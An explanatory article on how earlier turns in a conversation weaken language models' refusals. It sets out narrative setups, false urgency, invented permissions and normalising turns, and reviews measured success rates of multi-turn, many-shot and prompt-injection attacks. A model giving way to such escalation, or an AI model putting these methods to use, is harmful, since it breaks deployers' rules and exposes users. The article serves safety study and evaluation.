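# How earlier turns in a conversation weaken a language model's later refusals

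## What is a context window, and how can earlier messages be used against a model?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes how probable each possible next word or word fragment is, picks one, appends it and repeats. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers train such models to hold conversations and to turn down some requests. A *refusal* is a reply in which the model declines a request because its training or instructions forbid it. A *jailbreak* is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks fit into a single message, while a *multi-turn attack* spreads over two or more turns, each made up of one user message and the model's reply. Multi-turn attacks are possible because each reply depends on the whole conversation so far, much of which the user wrote.

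### What the model reads

Before a message reaches the model, software splits it into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The *context window* is the text the model can read when it produces a reply, and developers measure its size in tokens. The reply also takes up space in the window. Anthropic's technical documentation page *Context windows* compares the window to a working memory, distinct from the much larger body of text used in training. By mid-2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models had windows of a million tokens, enough to hold several long novels.

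The text is a list of messages, each labeled with a *role*. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, lists five roles. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever builds an application on the model, user messages from the person typing, assistant messages from the model, and tool messages from programs such as a web search. The *system prompt* is the set of instructions that the company deploying the model places before the conversation. Despite its name, it goes in a developer message in OpenAI's scheme. A shop with a model on its website would use the system prompt to list what it sells and what the assistant must not do.

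The model keeps no record of its own between turns. Its parameters, the numbers set during training, stay fixed during a chat. By default, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the application sends the full history with every request. In the page's sample code, a two-word greeting uses 12 input tokens, while a request containing that greeting, the reply "Hello!" and a follow-up question uses 30. OpenAI likewise describes each text request as "independent and stateless". Both companies can also store a conversation on their own servers so that the application doesn't have to resend it, but OpenAI still bills every earlier token as input.

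Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 45 multi-turn attack methods, put this into a formula. For a single conversation it comes down to two lines:

$$r_t \sim V(\cdot \mid q_t, H_{t-1})$$

$$H_t = H_{t-1} \cup \{(q_t, r_t)\}$$

Here $q_t$ is the user's message at turn $t$, $r_t$ is the reply, $V$ is the model, and $H$ is the history, which initially contains the system prompt if there is one. The sign $\sim$ means that the reply is drawn from a probability distribution, so the same transcript can yield a refusal one time and an answer another. The union sign is a slight simplification because it ignores the order of messages, which matters.

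At turn 1, the model's input is the system prompt and the user's message $q_1$. At turn 2, the input also includes the model's reply $r_1$ and the user's next message $q_2$. Any concession in $r_1$ is now part of the input. An attacker who can steer $r_1$ can therefore add text to the history in two ways, by typing it and by getting the model to write it.

The conversation history given to a model can also be inaccurate or incomplete. OpenAI and Anthropic both state that developers using the programming interface can insert "assistant" messages that the model never produced. When a conversation outgrows the context window, ChatGPT cuts part of the history and keeps the newest and most relevant material. The user may not know which parts remain in the window. Anthropic offers a function that summarizes older turns. The summary could keep a false statement from an early turn but omit the exchange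 that cast doubt on it.

### Who writes into the context

Besides text from users and deploying companies, a turn's input may contain retrieved passages, tool outputs and memory summaries, according to *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of research on extended conversations (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI ranks these sources by authority, and when two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranking one.

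| Author | Route into the context | Rank of an instruction found there, under OpenAI's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying company | System prompt, sometimes later messages | Below OpenAI's own rules, above the user |
| User | Typed messages | Below the deploying company |
| Writers of documents and web pages | Uploads, quotations, search results | None, unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it |
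| Tools | Output of programs | None, with the same exception |
| The model | Its earlier replies | None |
| Stored memory | Notes or summaries from earlier sessions | That of the message that carries them |

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, the equivalent document for the Claude models, gives similar guidance. The model should treat instructions inside an email or search result as information about that email or result, not as commands to follow. It should also be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic.

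Developers train models to follow these ranks, but OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully match its document. When the model computes a reply, the shop's rule and the customer's story are both tokens in one sequence. Role labels mark where each came from, and the model has learned, more or less reliably, to weigh them differently. OpenAI says that lower-ranking text, including the model's own previous messages, should not affect how the model interprets higher-ranking rules. Its examples of text that might do so are a command to ignore earlier instructions, a warning that thousands will die unless the model complies, an argument that the rules, properly understood, allow the request, and an attempt to get the model to play someone else.

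### Why refusals depend on context

Developers train refusals much as they train other behaviours. In preference training, the model produces several answers to a prompt, a person or another model marks the better one, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make similar answers more likely. For a dangerous request, the better answer is a refusal. Developers also add examples from testers who have tried to get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic reported that an early model trained with its "Constitutional AI" method used AI supervision instead of human data for all its harmlessness training.

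This training gives the model a tendency to refuse, and the strength of that tendency varies with everything in the context window. Model developers intend this. In one of Anthropic's examples, an airline's system prompt tells the assistant not to discuss current weather, even if a customer asks. A general-purpose assistant should answer a question about storms over Chicago, but the airline's assistant should politely decline, because a customer might take the answer as a forecast of delays. Companies that deploy a model can also loosen its defaults, such as by allowing violence in a fiction-writing application or telling the model to trust what users say about their occupation. Users can change some defaults too. In an example from OpenAI, the model should generally make fun of a user who asks it to, despite a default against abuse, but it must refuse to help with a bomb under a rule that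 neither users nor developers can override.

A model needs to use context to be a good assistant, but it has to take much of that context on trust. In *MT-JailBench*, a test bench for comparing multi-turn attacks, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) observe that many safety mechanisms are most reliable when the harmful intent is explicit and contained in one turn. The same intent is harder to recognise when it is spread over a conversation, and the early turns can set up a benign context, a cooperative stance and harmless-looking assumptions.

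### Four devices and one refund

Suppose a shop sells kitchen goods through an assistant that can issue refunds, and its system prompt forbids refunds more than 30 days after purchase. A customer who bought a kettle 45 days ago wants the money back. If the customer asks for a refund in the first message, the assistant declines. But the customer can first send other messages that make the assistant more likely to agree, and there are four main ways to do this.

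A *narrative setup* is a series of earlier turns establishing a story, role or purpose that shapes how the model interprets a later request. The customer might describe a staff-training exercise in which the assistant plays a clerk who can grant refunds at will. When the customer requests a refund, the request looks like part of the exercise, although the refund would be real.

*Manufactured urgency* is a false claim that delay or refusal will cause loss or harm. The customer says their rent payment will bounce tonight unless the money arrives first. The purchase is still 45 days old, but refusing now appears to harm the customer.

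A *false constraint* is any untrue statement in the conversation about what the model must, may or cannot do, including an invented permission. Here the customer misstates the rule itself, claiming that the shop extended its limit to 60 days last week. The assistant cannot dismiss this claim on its wording alone, because a real policy change can look the same. Anthropic lets the deploying company add a system message partway through a conversation, with the same authority as the original system prompt, so a genuine 60-day policy could appear mid-chat. Its role label would distinguish it from the customer's invention.

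*Normalising turns* are turns in the middle of a conversation, each acceptable or nearly so, that make the final request look like a small next step. Over several messages, the assistant agrees that a time limit can be hard on people who just miss it, that a late delivery is not the customer's fault, and that some goodwill would be fair. Each statement is reasonable for a shop assistant to make. But with these statements in the conversation history, a refund on day 45 looks close to what the assistant has already said, though it is still 15 days outside the 30-day rule.

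Real conversations combine these tactics, and an invented policy is easier to believe inside a story that explains how the customer heard of it. Some customers are also telling the truth, for example about a deadline, and the assistant usually can't check. This hardly matters for the kettle, because the shop sets the limit and no customer's circumstances override it. Honest and dishonest customers should get the same sympathetic refusal, perhaps with the name of a manager who can make exceptions. Other refusals are harder because whether the request is acceptable depends on whether the story is true.

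### How these attacks differ from their neighbours

In a single-prompt jailbreak, the attacker puts everything into one message, which may be long and may include an invented dialogue in which an assistant has already agreed to help. In *SoK*, Li and colleagues don't count such fabricated dialogues as multi-turn jailbreaks, which they define as using either at least two queries that the target model has actually answered or several coordinated conversations. The distinction matters when explaining why a jailbreak worked, because the target model made none of the concessions in a fabricated dialogue.

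Repeated asking exploits the randomness in the formula and needs no history. If a model complies with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. At 2% per attempt, an attacker has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 fresh conversations, without any story or deadline. To show that earlier turns weaken refusals, a study therefore has to find a larger effect than extra attempts alone would produce. Attempts within one conversation are also not independent, because each refusal joins the history and affects the next reply.

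In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page, email or file, and the model reads them while working for a user who doesn't know they are there. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in an article on productivity that ends with an instruction to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The user is the victim here, whereas in the kettle case the user is the attacker and the shop bears the loss. Both attacks can use the same technique, because a planted document can contain a false constraint as easily as a customer's message can.

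An attacker who splits a task never makes the forbidden request. They ask for parts that each look harmless and assemble the answers, so there may be no point at which the model should have refused but didn't. The kettle example has no counterpart to this, since a refund is a single act. Li and colleagues class splitting within one conversation as a form of "dialogue escalation", along with gradual persuasion and the shaping of context, and give a separate heading only to splitting across isolated sessions. Their grouping helps in deciding what a safety system must examine to notice an attack. To explain why a model grants a request in turn 8 that it would have refused in turn 1, the narrower usage is more suitable because it treats splitting as a different phenomenon.

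### Attack success rate and the judge

Researchers measure jailbreaks by the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attack attempts that a judge scores as having obtained the forbidden content. The judge is usually another language model with a set of grading instructions. In the notation of Li and colleagues it gives the output at turn $t$ a score $s_t$, and the attack succeeds if

$$s_t \geq \tau \quad \text{for some } t \leq N,$$

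where $\tau$ is a threshold and $N$ the largest number of turns the experiment allows. Both are choices of the experimenter. A lower threshold can only raise the ASR, and so can a larger $N$, because one sufficiently bad reply anywhere in the conversation is enough.

Measured attack success also depends on the judge. Suppose the shop assistant neither refuses nor pays, but writes that it will recommend the refund for approval. A yes-or-no judge must label that reply a success or a failure. A judge with a five-point scale can give it a 3, and whether that counts as success depends on the threshold. Zhang and colleagues ran several judges on the same attack outputs and found that measured success changed substantially, because judges draw the boundaries between failure, partial progress and success in different places. There is some evidence for using language models as judges. In *Beyond Single-Turn*,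 Li and colleagues cite a 2023 result in which strong models agreed with human evaluators over 80% of the time, but that study concerned the general quality of replies, and the figure may not hold for judgments of harmfulness.

Attack success rate (ASR) also depends on whether it is calculated per behaviour or per attempt. Zhang and colleagues define it as the percentage of 159 harmful requests, or behaviours, for which the attack obtained a satisfactory response. If an attacker may restart ten times per behaviour and succeeds once, that behaviour counts as a full success, while a count over single attempts would record one in ten. Published rates for the same attack on the same model can differ for this reason alone. The judge also differs from a monitor, the safety system that watches conversations in a deployed product. A judge is given the attacker's goal and scores the result for the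 experimenters, whereas a monitor has to infer the goal from whatever part of the conversation it has access to.

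## Do models give way more often over several turns than in one?

Most tested models give way more often over several turns than in one, some of them eight or nine times as often, but a few give way less often. It is hard to tell how much of the usual increase comes from the conversation itself, because an attacker who sends more messages gets more tries. The most direct evidence comes from paired tests, in which researchers attack the same model with single messages and with whole conversations and compare the attack success rates (ASR).

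### Fifteen closed models tested both ways

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, ran paired single-turn and multi-turn tests on 15 closed models, whose parameters are not released, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Both authors work at Cisco, which sells AI security software. In the single-turn test, each model received 2,006 messages, or 30,090 in all. In the multi-turn test, the attacker could adapt each message to the model's replies, and made 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations.

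Across models, attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% in a single turn and from 7.89% to 88.30% over several turns. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest single-turn rate, but its rate rose to 11.16% over several turns. GPT-5.4 went from 2.74% to 24.68%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 18.10% to 73.35%. A company comparing Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 on single-turn rates would find them about half a percentage point apart, but their multi-turn rates differ by more than 13 points. Model size did not predict multi-turn rates either. GPT-5.4's smaller versions, Mini and Nano, had rates of 12.18% and 12.61%, about half that of the flagship.

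Attacks on Amazon's three Nova models succeeded less often over several turns than in one. The success rate dropped from 64.91% in the single-turn test to 30.85% in the multi-turn test for Nova Micro, from 63.61% to 28.87% for Nova Lite, and from 34.05% to 7.89% for Nova 2 Lite, the lowest multi-turn rate in the study. This would be very unlikely if the conversations had opened with the same messages as the single-turn test, because an attack that works on the first message has already succeeded. The two tests must therefore differ in the kind of message they use, as well as in the number. A model might be weak against one-message tricks such as impersonation, which had the highest single-turn success rate of any technique (37.50%), and still resist gradual persuasion. This explanation is a guess, as Conley and Chang designed the study to compare models and do not claim to have found causes.

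xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast can run with or without a reasoning mode, in which the model works through intermediate steps before it answers. It gave way to 88.30% of multi-turn attacks without reasoning, the highest rate in the study, and 43.47% with it. The single-turn rate fell much less, from 34.15% to 23.98%. Conley and Chang kept the rest of the test identical, but outside testers cannot see whether xAI changes anything else between the two configurations. One pair of configurations is also weak evidence about reasoning in general. Still, a customer who picks the faster, non-reasoning configuration may be twice as vulnerable to multi-turn attacks without knowing it.

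The attacks fell into five main families: role-play, deliberate ambiguity, gradual escalation, reframing a request after a refusal, and splitting a task into parts. Averaged over all models, gradual escalation had the lowest success rate (20.04%) and role-play the highest (29.89%). The differences between models were much larger, with at least 79 percentage points between the most and least vulnerable models in every family. Cisco's totals include task-splitting, in which the forbidden request may never appear, so some of its multi-turn successes probably involve no weakened refusal.

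Cisco has a commercial interest in the result. In its summary of the study, it argues that protection has to move outside the model and that the findings should inform its product AI Defense. This is no reason to dismiss the results, but the test conditions favoured high success rates. Conley and Chang attacked models without the system prompts and content filters used in finished products. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang acknowledged that such layers "attenuate risk" but said they do not remove it. Cisco's researchers also chose their prompts partly for high success rates, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often ordinary users get forbidden answers. The researchers took their labels of success and failure from Cisco's existing evaluation system without rechecking them.

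### Open models, human attackers and scripted conversations

*Death by a Thousand Prompts*, an earlier Cisco study by Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), found a more uniform pattern. It tested eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and all eight had a higher ASR for multi-turn attacks than for single messages. The average rose from 13.11% to 64.21%. The smallest increase was 10.53 percentage points, for Google's Gemma 3 1B, and the largest was 73.48 points, for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Microsoft's Phi-4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had the same single-turn rate, 6.35%, but multi-turn attacks succeeded 54.20% of the time against Phi-4 and 39.66% against gpt-oss-20b. A language model judged the replies, and the authors warn that it may have produced both false positives and false negatives.

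OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss-20b, the document that accompanied its release, gives refusal rates of 96.0% to 98.2% on jailbreak tests, or failure rates of 1.8% to 4.0%. Chang and colleagues call their results at Cisco roughly consistent with the card. That is fair for their single-turn rate, but their multi-turn rate is about ten times the card's highest failure rate. Published safety scores often don't show this gap between single-turn and multi-turn results. Conley and Chang point out that two widely used benchmarks, HarmBench and AILuminate, are designed to test single turns, and that the main American and European AI risk frameworks call for adversarial testing without specifying whether it should cover multi-turn conversations.

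Researchers had noticed the gap well before Cisco measured it on commercial models. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had people attack models protected by the strongest defences published at the time. Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, released the results as a dataset of 537 successful conversations containing 2,912 messages, or about 5.4 messages each. The human attackers exceeded 70% ASR against defences that had reported single-digit rates under automated single-turn attacks. As a tougher comparison, the researchers also pooled six automated attacks and counted a success if any of them worked. But the human attacks differed from the automated ones both in being written by people and in running over several turns. An experienced person writing single messages might also have beaten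 the software.

Later work on the same dataset suggests that spreading an attack over several turns mattered less than it had seemed. In *M2S* ("multi-turn to single-turn"), researchers rewrote the human conversations as single structured messages. *M2S* reports success rates of 70.6% to 95.9% for these messages across several models, in the best case 17.5 points above the original conversations. The rewritten messages did benefit from those conversations, in which people had found out, turn by turn, which material worked.

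Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, built a much larger collection, with 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns covering 2,665 distinct harmful aims. They trained language models to write the conversations, tested them on several target models and kept the ones that succeeded often enough. Another model rewrote scripts that succeeded on some targets but failed on others. The attacker's messages in a finished script are fixed, so they cannot adapt to the target's replies as Cisco's attacker could. On GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, the scripts still succeeded on the first attempt 74.8% of the time according to one automated judge and 80.4% according to another. The older Scale AI conversations reached 40.2% and 70.1% on the same model.

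These rates are high, but Song and colleagues selected the scripts for success, so the rates show how badly a model can fail, not how often it would fail in a typical conversation. They also had a separate program write single-turn attacks for the same aims. The multi-turn scripts did better, by a margin that grew with the number of turns, and in one category six-turn scripts were 44.8 points ahead. Selection affects this comparison too, because the multi-turn scripts had survived several rounds of selection and rewriting. Song and colleagues also drew the category with the 44.8-point gap from the five in which single messages had done worst, where a large gap was most likely to appear.

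### Are more turns simply more tries?

A customer who asks five times for a refund on the kettle has five chances of meeting a lenient reply. The formula for repeated independent tries, $1-(1-p)^k$, with $p$ the chance of success per try and $k$ the number of tries, gives an idea of how far that alone could raise the ASR. For Claude Opus 4.5, which failed on 2.19% of Cisco's single messages, five tries would give

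$$1-(1-0.0219)^5 = 1-0.9781^5 \approx 0.105,$$

or 10.5%. Cisco measured 11.16%. With about 466 multi-turn attacks per model, the margin of error on that figure is nearly 3 points either way, so the two numbers are indistinguishable. For GPT-5.4 the same calculation gives 13.0%, about half of the 24.68% that Cisco measured. It would take about ten tries to get there.

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Calculated for five independent tries | Measured multi-turn ASR |
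|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 10.5% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 13.0% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 21.6% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 63.2% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 74.6% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 87.5% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 87.6% | 88.30% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 99.5% | 30.85% |

The agreement for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Grok without reasoning is striking, but it is only an illustration, partly because the calculation assumes five messages per attack. Conley and Chang report about 4.8 attacks per conversation and calculate the ASR per attack, but they do not state how many messages an attack contained. If it was ten, repetition alone would give Claude Opus 4.5 a rate of 19.9%, well above what Cisco measured. If each attack was a single message, repetition within an attack could not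 explain the rise. The messages also differed between the two tests, as the Nova results show, so the single-turn rate may be the wrong $p$ to start from.

A more general problem is that $p$ is an average over requests that differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose that a tenth of all requests succeed 21.9% of the time and the rest never do. The average is still 2.19%, but five tries now give only 7.1%, because trying again does nothing for the hopeless nine tenths. Whenever the chances vary in this way, the formula applied to the average overstates what repetition can achieve. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, therefore give each request its own probability of success, drawn from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. After a large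 number $N$ of tries, the expected ASR is then approximately

$$1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. A small $\alpha$ means that many requests have almost no chance of success, and the ASR then climbs slowly however often the attacker tries.

In *MultiBreak*, Song and colleagues repeated every scripted conversation up to ten times. One older set of three-turn scripts succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini on 1.9% of first attempts, close to the starting rate for Claude Opus 4.5. That figure is based on labels from Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to classify unsafe text. Using the other judge, GPT-4o-mini, the first-attempt rate was 55.2%, so the results depend heavily on the grading. From Llama Guard's 1.9%, the simple formula predicts about 9% after five attempts, but the observed rate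 by the same judge was 3.6% after five and 4.4% after ten. An attacker who changes approach after each refusal should do better than one who repeats a fixed script. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that blind repetition accounts for all of the increase from 2.19% to 11.16%.

Apart from blind repetition and a real effect of the conversation on the model, attackers may succeed more often over several turns because they learn from the model's replies. They can tell from a refusal which part of a request the model objected to, and from a partial answer what it will tolerate. An attacker could then use that knowledge to succeed with one message in a new conversation, much as the rewritten Scale AI attacks did. In that case the early turns would have improved the attacker's wording without making the model any more compliant. A paired test like Cisco's counts luck, learning and the influence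 of the earlier turns together, so its results don't show how much each contributes.

### Fixing the budget and the judge

Limiting the number of tries an attacker gets helps estimate how much the extra tries contribute. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang and colleagues ran five multi-turn attacks, first with budgets close to those of the original papers, up to 50 exchanges, and then with at most ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. On GPT-5, the success rate of an attack that can repeatedly backtrack fell from 81.1% to 45.9%. The rate for XTeaming, which uses several cooperating language models and can start over with a new plan, fell from 56.6% to 31.8%. A good part of the published success rate for attacks of this type therefore depends on how long the attacker was allowed to search.

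The attack success rate (ASR) of Crescendo, which leads a conversation step by step from harmless questions towards the forbidden one, hardly changed with the budget. On GPT-5, it was 24.1% with the large budget and 24.8% with the small one. On GPT-4o, an older and less resistant model, it was 74.2% with the large budget and 79.3% with the small one. Crescendo's success therefore does not depend on dozens of attempts, although ten exchanges still leave room for several.

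Zhang and colleagues then compared success rates from each attack's own judge in the large-budget runs with a stricter count, which required three different judges to agree. Under the stricter count, the success rate on GPT-5 fell from 71.1% to 12.0% for an attack built on small successive concessions, and from 24.1% to 19.0% for Crescendo. With both the small budget and the strict count, the five attacks succeeded 7.6% to 25.2% of the time on GPT-5 and 17.6% to 67.3% of the time on GPT-4o. These figures are more believable than the 80% and 90% in some attack papers, but they are still far from zero. They don't settle the comparison with single messages, because all five attacks were multi-turn.

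*Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares multi-turn attacks with stronger single-turn attacks than Cisco used. Cisco used a fixed list of 2,006 prompts, whereas the three single-turn methods in this paper search for one effective message, typically by writing a version, seeing how it does and revising it. The multi-turn attacks included four methods that need no training, such as Crescendo, and attackers trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward. The best single-turn method succeeded in 69% to 74% of cases on Qwen2.5-7B, depending on the set of requests, and in 45% to 51% on Llama 3.1 8B, beating all four untrained multi-turn methods on both models. However, the paper reports the strongest results overall for its own trained multi-turn method, which learns by estimating how much each turn contributed to a success.

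The order reversed on gpt-oss-20b, where none of the three single-turn methods succeeded more than 5.5% of the time, while one of the untrained multi-turn methods succeeded 27% to 41% of the time. Crescendo reached about 7% to 11%, and another multi-turn method 8.5% at most. Only multi-turn attacks succeeded often against this model, though not all of them did. A plausible explanation is that OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b well against harmful requests made in a single message, but less well against the same requests after a suitable build-up. The other two models were weak enough that a well-worded single message often succeeded. This explanation would also fit Cisco's finding that models with very low single-turn attack success rates, such as GPT-5.4, can lose much of their apparent advantage over several turns.

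Even this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the history on the model, because the methods differ in wording as well as in number of turns. To isolate it, researchers have to keep the final request the same and change what comes before it. They can do this while keeping the conversation the same length, or they can delete earlier messages from an attack and send the rest unchanged, as in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026).

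## Does the length of a conversation matter, or what its turns say?

By the tenth turn of an attack, a model has processed far more text than it would for a single message, and either the amount of that text or its content and order could weaken a refusal. In *SoK*, Li and colleagues call these two explanations the accumulation hypothesis and the organisation hypothesis. The accumulation hypothesis is that the volume of earlier text erodes safety behaviour, whatever the text is about. The organisation hypothesis is that the content and order of the turns matter, so the effect should persist if the volume stays fixed. For the shop assistant, the accumulation hypothesis predicts that a customer could get the late refund after a long enough chat about saucepans. The organisation hypothesis predicts that this chat would not help, but that a few messages about late deliveries and fairness might.

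In conversations of up to about ten turns, most of the evidence suggests that the content and order of the turns matter more than their number. In contexts as long as a novel, the amount of text seems to have an effect of its own, although the clearest demonstration also relied on a hostile instruction.

### Repeating a request and building up to it

Li and colleagues tested four models on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, in three ways. In the first, they asked directly. In the second, the attacker made the same request up to ten times in one conversation, rewording it after each refusal. In the third, the attacker began with safe, related topics and moved towards the request within ten turns. GPT-4o graded the replies from 1 to 5, and an attack counted as successful if any reply scored 4 or more.

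| Model | Asked once | Asked repeatedly | Approached gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Asking repeatedly raised the success rate by 2 to 6 percentage points. With 100 requests, an increase that small could be chance on any one model, though all four models showed one. The gradual approach added another 35 to 59 points. On GPT-4o, ten independent tries at 12% each would have given a success rate of 72%, almost exactly what the gradual approach reached, but ten tries in one conversation gave only 18%. The number of tries therefore explains little of the gradual approach's success here.

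The experiment less clearly rules out an effect from the amount of text. The repeated requests filled the conversation with refusals, and a model that has just refused five times may continue the pattern. Refusals also tend to be short, so the gradual conversations probably contained more text even though the number of turns was similar. A better control would be ten turns of harmless talk about something else, followed by the direct request. Without it, the results show that building up to a request works much better than repeating it, but not what effect a long, irrelevant conversation would have.

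### Rising, mild and shuffled turns

The second experiment in *SoK* comes closer to holding the amount of earlier conversation fixed. Li and colleagues took 50 harmful final requests and preceded each with a series of questions from a collection that labels each question by its level of malice. In one condition the level rose with each question, in another the questions stayed mild throughout, and in the third the levels came in random order. All three conditions had the same number of turns. The experiment tested seven older open models.

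| Model | Rising | Mild throughout | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

The advantage of rising questions over mild ones varied widely between models. On Llama-3, rising questions succeeded 82% of the time and mild ones 46%, but on Qwen2 the difference was two requests out of 50, and on both Vicuna models the two did equally well. Li and colleagues write in their summary that the rising series did best on all models, with the widest gaps on well-defended ones such as ChatGLM and Llama-3. The Vicuna results don't fit this summary well, and neither does ChatGLM's gap of only 8 points, a third of the gap on Gemma.

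Extra turns worked on Vicuna and Qwen2 without any escalation, which could support the accumulation hypothesis. But if only length mattered, the random order should have worked as well, and on the Vicuna models it was more than 70 points worse. A strong question near the start may have provoked a refusal that then stayed in the history. The mild questions were themselves slightly malicious and came from the same collection, so their content may have made the subject seem acceptable.

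The comparison between rising and random order is the clearest, because the range of malice levels stays the same and mainly their order changes. Order made a difference of 72 points on both Vicuna models, 34 on Llama-3 and 14 on ChatGLM, but only 6 each on Qwen2 and Gemma and none on Mistral. The gains in the paper imply that Mistral granted 68% of the final requests before any build-up, so it could hardly have shown a difference. On Gemma, the random order scored 18 points higher than the mild questions, so including stronger questions seems to have mattered more than their order.

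Single cells of this table may also be unreliable. On Qwen2 and both Vicuna models, the average harmfulness scores for rising and mild questions are identical to two decimal places. Three such matches would be surprising in separate runs, since models sample their replies at random. The two conditions may have shared some conversations, or the published figures may contain an error. In a follow-up test on Mistral, seven sets of runs began with the same first step, yet the success rate after that step ranged from 38% to 80%. With that much variation between runs, the large gaps on Vicuna and Llama-3 are more trustworthy than the gaps of 4 to 10 points elsewhere.

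### Removing the early turns

*Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* tested whether length matters by shortening attacks that had already succeeded. Researchers deleted the attacker's earliest messages and sent the rest, word for word, in a new conversation, where the target model wrote new replies. If a customer had obtained the refund with five messages, the test would send only the last one in a new conversation, then the last two in another, and so on, to find how many are needed to get the refund again.

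The shortest sequence that works is the *effective horizon*:

$$H_{\text{eff}} = \min\{k : \tilde{v}_k \geq v - \epsilon\}$$

Here $v$ is the judge's score for the original attack, $\tilde{v}_k$ is the score when only the last $k$ messages remain, and $\epsilon$ is the small loss the researchers tolerate. Dividing $H_{\text{eff}}$ by the original number of turns gives a ratio between 0 and 1, where 1 means the attack needed its whole history.

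The ratio averaged 0.512, or about two and a half messages out of five, across 111 successful five-turn attacks on Llama-3.3-70B. For two-turn attacks, it averaged 0.73 with one attack method and 0.68 with another, which the researchers tested on a smaller Llama model. A two-turn attack can only have a ratio of 0.5 or 1, so the final message alone was enough in about 54% and 64% of cases, respectively.

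If the length of the conversation were the main cause, an attack should become much less successful when half its history is removed. But the replay test is an imperfect measure of how much the early turns mattered. The attacker in these experiments is a language model that writes each message with the earlier ones in its context, so a later message may restate the setup. For example, a customer's fourth message might begin by repeating the whole story of the late delivery, and deleting the first three messages would not remove that story. The attacker may also have needed the early turns to find out what to write later, as the researchers stress.

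The measure also tends to come out low, because each length gets a fresh attempt and the shortest success counts. Suppose the last message alone works one time in five, while the full sequence works nine times in ten. The early turns clearly help, but in a fifth of the tests the measure will still record that one message was enough. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* suggests repeated replays as a remedy. Even with this bias, the average five-turn attack needed more than its last message, so some of the history contributed.

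In a further experiment, the researchers gave failed five-turn attacks another five turns, starting from the most promising point in the conversation. They compared keeping all the turns that led to that point with keeping a shortened history. Across six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the success rate of one attack method rose by an average of 10.5 points with the full history and 17.4 points with the shortened one. For a second method, the gains were 14.2 and 19.2 points. The accumulation hypothesis predicts the opposite. The comparison isn't quite even, because finding the shortened history took extra replays against the target model, but given these results it is hard to see how more text could be weakening these models' refusals.

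### Hundreds of examples in one message

The best-known evidence for length comes from prompts far longer than these conversations. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues filled a single prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then put the real request at the end. Most of their experiments used Claude 2.0, Anthropic's 2023 model. Five examples had no effect on its refusals, but 256 consistently got it to comply. On requests for malicious uses, the attack's success rate was still rising when the prompt reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

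The rise followed a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful reply} \mid n \text{ examples})] = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

The left side measures how improbable the harmful reply is, averaged over many requests. It shrinks as the number of examples $n$ grows. $C$ sets the starting level, $\alpha$ the speed of the decline, and $K$ the floor it approaches. For a made-up example, suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, $K$ is 0, and a one-word harmful answer has a probability of 1% after 16 examples. The negative logarithm of 0.01 is about 4.6. Quadrupling the examples to 64 halves that to 2.3, a probability of 10%. At 256 examples it halves again, and the probability rises to 32%.

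Anil and colleagues found curves of the same shape when models learned harmless tasks from examples in the prompt, an ability called *in-context learning*. Many-shot jailbreaking seems to be a case of it, which would explain why larger models, being better at learning from examples, often needed fewer of them before complying. This also makes the attack hard to train away. Further safety training raised the models' initial resistance, so that an attack needed more examples, but left the rate at which resistance fell largely unchanged.

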